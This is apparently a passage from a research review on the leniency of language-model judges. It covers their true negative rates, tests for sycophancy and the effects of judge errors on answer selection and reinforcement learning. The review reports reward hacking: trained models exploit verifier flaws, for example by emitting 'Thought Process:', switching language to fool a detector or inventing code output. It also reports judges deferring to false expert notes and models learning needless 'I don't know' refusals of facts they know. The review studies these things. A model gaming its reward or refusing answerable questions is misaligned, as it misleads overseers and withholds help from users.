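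Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect runs in one direction because the judge already tends to accept answers, so "yes" examples reinforce that tendency, while "no" examples have to counteract it. Their own figures fit this poorly, because with balanced examples the share of answers the judge accepted was within 2.5 points of the share humans accepted. The researchers didn't record how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" in each case, which would have been a better test.

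Something else about the mostly-"yes" examples may have caused the jump. There was only one such set, used on both benchmarks, and its mix of question types differed from that of the other sets. Even with just one example in the prompt, acceptance on NExT-QA varied by 18 points depending on which of five examples was used. A "yes" example gave higher acceptance than a "no" example on both benchmarks, but only by 5 to 7 points. A larger test would need several sets of examples for each mix of "yes" and "no" answers, and more than one small judge.

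If the effect is general, the single "valid" example in Jain and colleagues' instructions may have contributed to the low TNRs on student feedback. A general tendency to say "yes" is a less likely explanation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models leaned toward "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

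### A judge has no single TNR

A judge's true negative rate is specific to the generator and the kind of task it was measured on. A developer who switched the generator from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B would have to measure the judge again, because correcting the new scores with the old rates would add further error.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance that a judge accepts a wrong answer as specific to that answer. A given judge almost never accepts some errors and almost always accepts others. Its overall rate of accepting wrong answers is therefore an average over the errors the generator tends to make, so the paper recommends measuring it on the generator's own errors rather than on invented ones or another model's. Kim and colleagues similarly advise checking each pair of generator and judge against known answers.

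The task can matter as much as the generator. In *Verification Mirage*, five models accepted their own wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. Lu and colleagues found that, relative to how well models solved the tasks, judges did better on logic and mathematics than on factual knowledge. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku without solving it, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

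In an extreme case reported in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), gpt-oss-120b judged mathematical proofs under the condition that it reject no more than 5% of valid ones. It rejected 54.4% of invalid proofs for problems from Hard2Verify but none in two other collections, where it could meet the condition only by accepting every proof. The difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Each collection had between 35 and 50 valid proofs, so the condition allowed only one or two wrongful rejections, and one more could have reduced the share of invalid proofs rejected to zero.

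### What remains unknown

These experiments mostly varied one influence at a time, so it isn't clear how the effects combine. A strong generator from the judge's own family might produce errors that are especially hard to catch, or the effects of generator strength and shared family might largely overlap. Most of the judges were small or fairly old models, and stronger ones may respond differently.

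It is also unclear whether training causes the bias. One possible cause is preference training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people like. If people like agreement, the model may learn to approve too readily. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after the training that follows the initial learning from text. After this training, the models accepted more of their own answers, both right and wrong, but became more useful judges of answers from other model families.

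This is weak evidence against preference training in particular. The comparison covers several kinds of training at once, and Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The models' own errors had also changed and may have become harder to catch. Lu and colleagues do not establish where the bias comes from.

Research on a related behaviour, following cues in a prompt such as a suggested answer, suggests that training can strengthen an existing tendency. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found a faint internal signal for this behaviour before alignment tuning and a signal three to five times as strong afterwards. Following a cue isn't the same as judging an answer, however. The evidence about individual training stages also comes from only one model family.

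AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, show how a more decisive study might work. They asked models at different stages of training whether political claims were true, and varied only the job of the person who posted each claim. One openly published training recipe made models more doubtful of people in lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point. Meta's training of the same starting model didn't have this effect. In the model they studied most closely, the change appeared while the model was learning from example conversations, before preference training.

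Their experiment measured reactions to the speaker, not overall leniency. Researchers could test whether preference training lowers the TNR by giving a judge the same answers at each stage of training and reporting its accuracy on the right and wrong ones separately. They would need to repeat this with several training recipes, since AlDahoul and Zaki found that two recipes can affect the same model differently.

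## Is this sycophancy, and what other tests can detect it?

Whether a judge that accepts most wrong answers is sycophantic depends on why it accepts them. The answer often reaches the judge inside a user's message, so a model trained to please users may endorse it because it treats the answer as something the user believes, or hopes is right. Models do give way to users when they act as judges. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models judge texts for safety, toxicity and similar properties, then objected to the verdicts. Scripted objections changed 25–71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, while neutral variations such as asking again changed only 2–9%.

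The argument against calling this sycophancy is that no user objects or states a view in ordinary judging. The instructions may also warn the judge about mistakes, as those of Jain and colleagues did. Missed errors alone can produce a high TPR and a low TNR. A judge that misses the mistake in feedback B will accept it no matter who wrote it. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations can also make judges more lenient without any pressure from a user.

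Split accuracy can't show whether a judge is sycophantic. A sycophantic judge accepts an answer it would have rejected if nobody had seemed to favour it, but TPR and TNR are calculated only from the verdicts the judge gave. The judge's written explanations don't settle the question either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled the sources of paired answers and then swapped the labels. Judges chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source than when the labels were reversed, yet their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

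A better test keeps the answer fixed and changes something else. Until such a test shows that a judge responds to someone's apparent opinion, "agreeableness bias" is a safer name than "sycophancy".

### Adding someone with an opinion

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compares two ways of presenting the same counterargument to a model. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, so that the first model was right in about half the pairs and the other model in the rest. In one condition, the other model's reasoning was presented as the user's next message. In the other, the first model saw both answers side by side in a single message and judged which was more accurate.

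The models adopted the counterargument 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time when it was presented side by side. Seven of the eight models adopted it more often as a follow-up, and five of those differences were statistically significant. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest difference, at 86.0% against 56.5%. GPT-4o-mini adopted it significantly less often as a follow-up, at 37.6% against 46.1%.

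If adopting a counterargument counts as accepting it, the averages give a TPR and a TNR for each condition.

| | Side by side | As a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Right counterarguments adopted (TPR) | 56% | 66% |
| Wrong counterarguments rejected (TNR) | 69% | 55% |

In signal detection terms, the follow-up lowered the decision threshold by about 0.33, while d′, which measures how well the models distinguished right from wrong counterarguments, fell only from 0.64 to 0.54. The models mostly became more likely to accept a counterargument, whether it was right or wrong.

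The user may not be the cause of the agreement. In the follow-up condition, the model had already given an answer, and the counterargument came last in its input. The message also contained no personal opinion, just a request to assess some reasoning and take the model's earlier analysis into account.

Two shorter follow-ups come closer to isolating the effect of the user's view, because both came at the same point in the conversation and neither gave a reason. The models abandoned 16.4% of their right answers when the message presented only the rival answer and asked them to assess it, and 75.7% when it said "The answer should be" followed by the rival answer. A model could still have read the second message as an instruction, or as coming from someone who had seen the answer key.

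Hu and Qu (2026) removed the speaker in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets, then answered them again after reading inserted text. In the main conditions, the text was six lines that each asserted the same wrong answer.

| Inserted text | Right answers given up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
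| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect appeared without a speaker, and attributing the lines to people reduced it. This supports the idea that models endorse what they are shown but counts against deference to a person as the main reason. The expert panel did add 13 points, but that needn't be flattery, since trusting experts is often sensible.

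These small models were also unstable. They abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers even when the six lines asserted the correct answer without attributing it to a speaker. Which answer the lines asserted therefore accounts for about 41 of the 66.5 points.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four model judges that could check AI agents' work by running code, inspecting files and querying databases. The researchers then repeated the reviews with a false note added. To contradict the judge's first verdict, the note said that a domain expert had already examined the work and was confident that it did, or did not, meet all the requirements.

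With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent anyway. Another model compared the reviews with and without the note, and classified 67–75% of such reversals by the two Claude judges as cases where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then followed the note instead. This is stronger evidence of deference than a low TNR, because the judge had apparently found the right answer.

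But deference didn't generally make these judges lenient. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes claiming success. A deferential judge accepts a wrong answer only if it defers to something favourable, and in ordinary judging that could only be the answer itself or its explanation.

The apparent harm from pressure also depends on which side the pressure favors. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), judges' agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48% when a challenger claimed authority and always argued against the judge's first verdict. Agreement fell by only 3.3 points when the researchers balanced which side the challenger argued for.

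The judges' initial accuracy explains part of this. In the one-sided version, 68% of the first verdicts matched human preferences. The judges reversed 45% of those and 54% of the rest, so they were more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one. But 64% of the reversals changed a right verdict to a wrong one, because more of the first verdicts were right. *Jagged Judges* also challenged judges by arguing against their first verdicts, so its finding that most changes moved away from the truth may partly reflect initial accuracy too.

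### Reversing the question

A judge might accept wrong answers just because it tends to output "yes". Researchers can test this by asking both "Is this correct?" and "Is this incorrect?" about the same answers.

Suppose the illustrative judge, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, grades 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. When asked whether each answer is correct, it outputs "yes" 171 times. If this comes from a habit of answering "yes", it will also output "yes" about 171 times when asked whether each answer is incorrect, so about 85.5% of all its replies will be "yes". If it instead classifies those 171 answers as correct, it will output "yes" to the reversed question only 29 times, and 50% of all its replies will be "yes".

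In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun tested five models with several wordings of each question. He used seven English tasks, one German task and one Polish task, all based on legal texts. One wording offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

On the plain English question, all five models said "yes" less often than they had chosen the matching option. GPT-4o chose that option 63% of the time but said "yes" only 37% of the time. Braun concludes that models lean toward "no". However that lean is interpreted, the evidence for it comes from the English tasks, because the German and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern.

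The plain question fits that conclusion, but the reversed one fits it poorly. The paper compares the number of "no" replies with the number of times the model chose the second option, but when the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means the first option. The "agree" and "disagree" questions are a more direct check, because a consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of them for each text. The paper's counts give these shares of "yes" across both questions combined.

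| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned toward "yes" in English. But all five rejected the statement more often under both wordings than when they chose between the named options. They said "no" more often when asked if they agreed, and "yes" more often when asked if they disagreed.

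A habit of saying yes can't explain this result. It would make the models endorse "this clause is valid" more often when asked the plain question than when given two options, but they endorsed it less often. Part of the drop may come from the two-option wording, which always listed "this clause is valid" first and so could have led the models to choose it more often.

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 14 judges. In one of the four tasks, judges decided whether an answer was truthful or, in the reversed version, whether it was not truthful. Over all four tasks, the Llama models leaned toward "yes" by at most 2.4 points, and OpenAI's models leaned toward "no" by at most 1.4. The largest lean in the study was 18 points toward "no", in the small Qwen 2.5 3B. By comparison, the illustrative judge's lean would be about 35 points if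 its leniency came entirely from saying "yes".

Reversing the wording caused contradictions. GPT-5-mini gave incompatible verdicts on 5.7% of items, whereas its verdicts varied on only 0.8% when the researchers repeated the same question. A model that has trouble with negation could produce such contradictions without any tendency to agree.

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, give an example in which GPT-4 was shown five answers to a mathematics problem. It named the third when asked which were correct, and the third, fourth and fifth when asked which were incorrect. Models that contradicted themselves more also tended to do worse on a separate test of negation, with a correlation of 0.67. That comparison included only six models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4 did become more consistent when the prompt explained what "incorrect options" meant.

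*FramingQA* (2026) separates some of these influences by varying both whether a question names the right or a wrong answer and whether the wording is negated. It treats the resulting errors as reasoning from a false assumption in the question, without social pressure.

A judge can pass the reversal test and still have a very low TNR. A judge that flatters the answer's author and a judge that can't find the errors would both call a wrong answer correct, however the question is worded.

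### Grading answers with no content

In 2024, *Judging the Judges* tested whether judges would accept implausible answers. The judges graded three wrong replies to trivia questions: "Yes", "Sure" and a copy of the question. As a control, they also graded a reference answer copied word for word.

Judges generally rejected the copied question, but some, notably Llama-2-70B, accepted many of the "Yes" and "Sure" replies. Llama-2-70B did this even though it agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. The plausibility of the replies can hardly explain this, since "Sure" does not name an author when the question asks who wrote a book.

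However, the judge may have graded a reference answer instead of "Sure". It was given both, and the paper suggests that some judges may have made this mistake. Some judges also rejected an answer that repeated the reference word for word, which suggests that they had trouble with the task itself. Repeating the test without reference answers would rule out the first mistake.

Passing this test is weak evidence of how well a judge handles realistic mistakes. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI.

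### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

A judge that must choose between a right and a wrong answer can't accept both. The decision threshold no longer matters, so the test measures how well the judge tells the two apart. Under signal detection theory, the share of pairs it gets right should be

Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the illustrative judge, with a d′ of 1.08, this is 78%. Under the leniency model, the judge chooses correctly whenever it can assess at least one of the answers, and otherwise guesses. That gives

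1 − ½ × (1 − J)²

or 69% for a J of 0.21. A judge with no ability to tell the answers apart would score 50% under either model.

If a judge does well on such pairs but accepts most of the same wrong answers when it sees them alone, inability explains less of its low TNR. The judge may be too lenient or reluctant to contradict whoever wrote the answer, and the test can't separate the two. The right answer may also help the judge spot the wrong one, much as a reference answer would. For example, a judge that sees feedback A next to feedback B will notice that they recommend different fixes, which gives it a reason to work through both.

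Paired choice also introduces order effects. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the two answers in each pair on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately difficult comparisons. The swap changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts and 32.0% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Showing every pair in both orders limits the effect on measured accuracy, because a judge that always picks the first answer then scores exactly 50%.

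### Asking where the error is

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason and still get credit for a true negative. It might reject feedback B because of its tone. Asking the judge to locate the error prevents this. For feedback B, it would have to point out that the first line overwrites the 3. ProcessBench is a test of this kind.

If the judge replies "no error" to a flawed solution, the cause is as unclear as for any other acceptance. To learn more, researchers could tell the judge that each wrong answer it accepted contains an error and ask where the error is. If the judge finds the errors, it was able to catch them but accepted the answers anyway.

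The weakness of this follow-up is that a judge may invent an error because someone has said there is one. In a separate experiment by Brown and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error an agent's failed attempt contained. Telling it in a note that a particular kind of error was present made it mark more kinds than it had without a note, but only asking it to check for that error had much less effect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which examines overcorrection in models that check code against requirements, raises a similar concern about prompting for explanations and fixes.

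Researchers can measure this by also telling the judge that some correct answers contain errors, and counting how many errors it invents. They also need to allow for lucky guesses, since a random choice finds the faulty step in a five-step solution a fifth of the time.

The table compares the tests. A positive result is one in which the change affects the judge's replies as described.

| Test | What varies | What a positive result shows | Rival explanation that survives |
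|---|---|---|---|
| User's follow-up (Kim and Khashabi) | Whether a counterargument comes as a later message or side by side | Acceptance depends on how the conversation presents the argument | The model favours the last thing it read |
| Removing the speaker (Hu and Qu) | Who, if anyone, asserts the answer | The source adds to the effect of the text | The model reasonably trusts the source |
| False expert note (Brown and colleagues) | What an expert supposedly concluded | The judge gives up verdicts that were right | The judge trusts experts in general, without trying to please anyone |
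| Reversed wording (Braun; Hwang and colleagues) | Whether "yes" means correct or incorrect | The judge favours one word regardless of its meaning | The judge has trouble with negation |
| Empty answers (*Judging the Judges*) | Whether the answer has any relevant content | The judge accepts without being persuaded by the content | The judge grades the wrong text |
| Paired choice | Whether the judge sees a wrong answer alone or beside a right one | The judge can tell apart answers that it accepts singly | The right answer acts as a reference |
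| Error location | Whether the judge gives a verdict or looks for a known error | The judge can find errors in answers it accepted | The judge guesses, or learns from the hint that an error exists |

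## What happens when such a judge selects answers or trains models?

The harm from a low TNR depends on whether developers use the verdicts to select answers or to train a model.

### Selecting answers

In the simplest form of selection, a generator keeps answering the same question until the judge accepts an answer, and the user receives only that one. If the generator is right a share θ of the time, each attempt gives an accepted right answer with probability θ × TPR and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR). Therefore

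accuracy of accepted answers = θ × TPR ÷ [θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)]

If the generator is right half the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.375), or only 56.1%, after selection by the illustrative judge (TPR 96%, TNR 25%). With a neutral threshold, the same judge might reach 70.5% on both rates, which would raise accuracy to 70.5%.

The TNR matters more here because selection multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by TPR ÷ (1 − TNR). This factor is 1.28 for the illustrative judge. A perfect TPR would raise it only to 1.33, making 57.1% of the selected answers correct. Doubling the TNR to 50% would raise it to 1.92, making 65.8% of them correct.

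A low TPR mainly leads to extra attempts. The table adds a strict judge with the illustrative judge's two rates swapped. The table's figures assume that the generator is right half the time on every question, that verdicts on separate attempts are independent, and that the user receives the last attempt if the judge rejects them all.

| Judge | Attempts per accepted answer | Accuracy, up to 2 attempts | Accuracy, up to 10 attempts | Accuracy, no limit |
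|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 1.2 | 55.3% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| TPR 70.5%, TNR 70.5% | 2.0 | 60.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| TPR 25%, TNR 96% | 6.9 | 55.3% | 77.4% | 86.2% |

With at most two attempts, the gain in accuracy is θ × (1 − θ) × J, where θ is the generator's accuracy and J is the judge's accuracy on correct answers plus its accuracy on incorrect answers, minus 1. The lenient and strict judges have the same J, so they do equally well. With ten attempts, the strict judge gives accuracy 21 points higher. However, on questions that the generator gets right only one time in ten, the strict judge would need about 16 attempts per accepted answer.

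More attempts hardly help with the lenient judge, because it soon accepts an answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same problem with unit tests, which let some faulty programs through. They found that false acceptances cap the accuracy of resampling however many attempts are allowed, and that the best number of attempts was often below ten. On a question the generator can't solve, each further attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Even a judge with a TNR of 96% would accept at least one of ten wrong answers about a third of the time.

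Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. For the illustrative judge, it is 6.1 points. They compared predicted gains with the actual gains from resampling, using all 144 pairings of 12 models and up to ten attempts per question. The two correlated, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. Predicted gains were largest when the paired models came from different families.

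A correlation shows that the formula ranks pairings well, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts the size of the gain. The formula will tend to overstate the gain when questions vary in difficulty. If the generator were right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, unlimited resampling with the illustrative judge would raise its accuracy from 50% to only 52.2%.

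Selection also makes the judge's own pass rate less trustworthy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them to choose one. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one at random raised the share that the judge accepted from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

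### Verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward, such as 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model writes four right answers and four wrong ones. A perfect judge accepts only the four right answers, so the average reward is 0.5, and the right answers score half a point above average and the wrong ones half a point below.

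If the judge accepts all four right answers and three of the four wrong ones, the average score is 0.875. Each accepted answer scores 0.125 above the average, so training reinforces the three wrong ones as strongly as the four right ones and makes only the rejected answer less likely.

Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over many questions. The illustrative judge gives right answers an average reward of 0.96 and wrong ones 0.75, so the difference, J, is 0.21. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, when errors are random, wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. When J is positive, noise mainly changes how fast the model learns. By this account, even the illustrative judge could improve a model, though slowly.

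Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write code and randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within a point of its score when trained on correct results, although the margins of error mean the loss could be larger.

### How often verifiers err, and in which direction

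*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. The verifiers in these studies include language-model judges, unit tests and rule-based programs that compare a final answer with a reference. The verifiers' error rates vary widely, as three examples from mathematics show.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
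| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Gupta and Joshi take the first two rows from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) and the last from *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026). Researchers made the wrong answers in the last row by corrupting right ones, so the errors may have been easy to spot. Rule-based programs can be much stricter outside mathematics. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they rejected 42–65% of right answers to general-science questions.

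The highest false-acceptance rates come from answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of answers that were only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. When a judge with this weakness provided the reward for training, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a verifier's errors affects training more than the error rate does.

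### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or answer. A model can learn to trigger only systematic errors. They added both kinds of error to an otherwise perfect checker and trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

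Random errors and systematic false rejections, even extreme ones, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both still improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and the model's progress stalled. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the checker accepted every answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when it accepted every answer containing "python". In the "python" case, the model began to write code and make up the code's output.

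The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to give answers that were too high or too low.

These errors were artificial, but Zhou found a similar effect with an ordinary judge. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems without reasoning at length, to keep its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without a reference, and Zhou then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted.

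| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| TPR | 96% | 97% |
| TNR | 35% | 9% |

The TPR and TNR come from one of three training runs, and the other two gave similar results. The judge began with nearly the same rates as the illustrative judge. Its J then fell from 0.31 to 0.06 because the answers had changed, not because the judge had become more lenient. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones. So did other models, including the larger Qwen3-14B, which accepted 57% of the old wrong answers and 77% of the new ones.

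Rewarding answers that matched the answer key didn't inflate the judge's pass rate, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts. Its size depended on how often the model was wrong. When the model could reason at length and was right 76–88% of the time before training, the judge overstated the model's pass rate by 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 points in the main test. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

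Other imperfect verifiers did less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three model families with unit tests that accepted some faulty programs, and the share of reward going to such programs didn't grow in any family. Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with judges that predicted the test results. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training and reached 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one and 0.900 with the tests themselves. Both judges clearly helped, though each was used in only one training run.

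### What models learn from lenient and strict judges

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026) compared lenient and strict versions of the same judges. Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each judge gave a probability that the answer was right, and they varied the minimum probability for acceptance.

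At the default cut-off of 50%, four judges accepted 62–87% of the untrained models' answers, including 18–55% of the wrong ones. At the strictest setting, they accepted about 35% of all answers and at most 3% of the wrong ones, but rejected 43–59% of the right ones. The table shows Llama's results on new questions after training with the Qwen3.5-9B judge. In the score, a right answer counts as 100, "I don't know" as 50 and a wrong answer as 0. The untrained model scored 80.7.

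| Reward | Judge's TPR | Judge's TNR | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, default cut-off | 87% | 51% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 |
| Judge, accepting as many answers as the answer key | 74% | 82% | 68% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 |
| Judge, accepting about 50% | 58% | 94% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 |
| Judge, accepting about 35% | 44% | 98% | 38% | 0% | 61% | 69.0 |
| Answer key | | | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 |

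The model learned from the lenient judge to answer almost everything. It also memorised some of the wrong answers the judge had accepted, but mostly for the training questions. On those questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

The strict judge's errors spread much further. The training set contained 12 right answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, and the judge rejected 11 of them. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of present-day ones. It still knew most of the capitals, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the questions it had refused correctly.

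Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When random rejections made Llama refuse equally often overall, it lost about half of these capitals. But when Yue and Vance copied a more moderate judge's rejections and changed only the 12 verdicts, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals with all 12 answers accepted and 90% with all 12 rejected.

The effect of a rejection spreads to new questions when the model can recognise the kind of question it applies to. The effect of a false acceptance can also spread if the grader accepts answers because of their form. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions too. The same reliance on form may explain why the "python" error was so destructive, since a model can answer any sum with code, while a wrong capital fits only one question.

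The lenient judge did limited damage partly because the training method penalised models for moving far from their original behaviour. In two runs without that penalty, Llama's accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% with a lenient judge.

### Which error costs more

In the trivia study, a wrong answer and a needless "I don't know" each lost the model half a point, so whether a stricter judge helped depended on how often the model was already right. Before training, 83% of Llama's answers were right, about five for every wrong one, and no stricter setting of this judge improved its score. Only 65% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were right. Its score rose from 65.5 at the default cut-off to 70.4 when the judge accepted half of all answers (excluding one run in which the model refused every question), then fell to 66.9 at the strictest setting.

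In selection, over-acceptance matters more when attempts are easy to generate and a wrong answer would do harm. Over-rejection matters more when attempts are hard to generate or right answers are scarce, and it can also skew the selection toward easier problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, which describes a judge that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who used that judge to choose solutions for training would lose about half of the right solutions to the hardest problems.

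In training, over-acceptance is more dangerous when a model can win approval with the same trick on many questions. Over-rejection is worse when it falls on one kind of question and the model can get more reward by refusing to answer. With random errors, the difference seems small. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rate or Fate?*, at a J of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. They also cite Plesner and colleagues as advising that avoiding false acceptances should come first, but Plesner and colleagues write that their experiment can't establish a general preference.

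## Can a judge be made to reject more wrong answers?

Raising a judge's TNR alone is easy, because a program that rejects every answer has a TNR of 100% and a TPR of 0%. A remedy is useful only if the extra rejections fall mostly on wrong answers, so its effect on right answers has to be measured too.

Suppose a random 8% of the answers accepted by the illustrative judge (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) are rejected instead. Its TNR rises to 31% and its TPR falls to 88%. Making the judge stricter should reduce TPR less. Under signal detection theory, its TPR would still be 94% at a TNR of 31%. A remedy that does no better than that stricter judge has only moved the decision threshold, which is worth doing only if the judge was too lenient.

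### Changing the instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Cai and colleagues tried five such sentences on ten of their judges, which assessed answers to questions about images while reading persuasive explanations. The table gives the ten judges' average rates and Youden's J calculated from those averages. For comparison, the last row shows the same judges without explanations.

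| Added instruction | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 24.4% | 0.13 |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 85.7% | 30.4% | 0.16 |
| Work out your own answer first | 86.7% | 27.5% | 0.14 |
| The explanation may bias you | 88.3% | 25.3% | 0.14 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 88.8% | 25.2% | 0.14 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 88.2% | 24.2% | 0.12 |
| None, and no explanation shown | 77.5% | 40.2% | 0.18 |

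The paper reports that the conservative instruction and solving first raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, respectively. These are relative increases, equal to 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points. It also reports that the acceptance of right answers (TPR) rose by 11% and 12%, but the baseline for those figures is the same judges' results without any explanation. Compared with the results for the same explanations without the added sentence, TPR fell by 3.0 and 2.0 points.

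The average rates correspond to a d′ of 0.52 with no added instruction, 0.55 with the conservative one and 0.51 with solving first. So the two best prompts mostly made the judges stricter. Hiding the explanation made them stricter still, and d′ was again 0.51. A developer who wants a higher TNR and doesn't need the judge to read the explanation would raise TNR more by leaving the explanation out than by adding any of the five sentences.

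The averages also hide large differences between judges. The conservative instruction raised the TNR of Gemma 3-12B by 22.7 points, from 25.8% to 48.5%, but lowered that of InternVL3.5-8B by 1.0 point. Gemma 3-12B's TPR fell by 15.0 points. Its J rose from 0.16 to 0.24 while its d′ stayed at 0.64, as expected if a judge that was too lenient changed only its threshold. Gemma 3-4B behaved similarly. Across the other judges, the instruction raised the average TNR by only 2 points and left the average TPR almost unchanged.

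Solving first worked best with Gemini 3 Flash, whose TNR rose by 6.6 points while its TPR fell by 0.2 points. Gemini 3 Flash also answered more of the questions correctly than any other judge, at 73.9%. GPT-5.4 mini gained only 1.4 points. It had written the answers under review, so it may often have repeated the same mistakes when solving the questions again. With only one judge of each kind, the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the idea that solving first helps when the judge can solve the problem and doesn't share the generator's errors.

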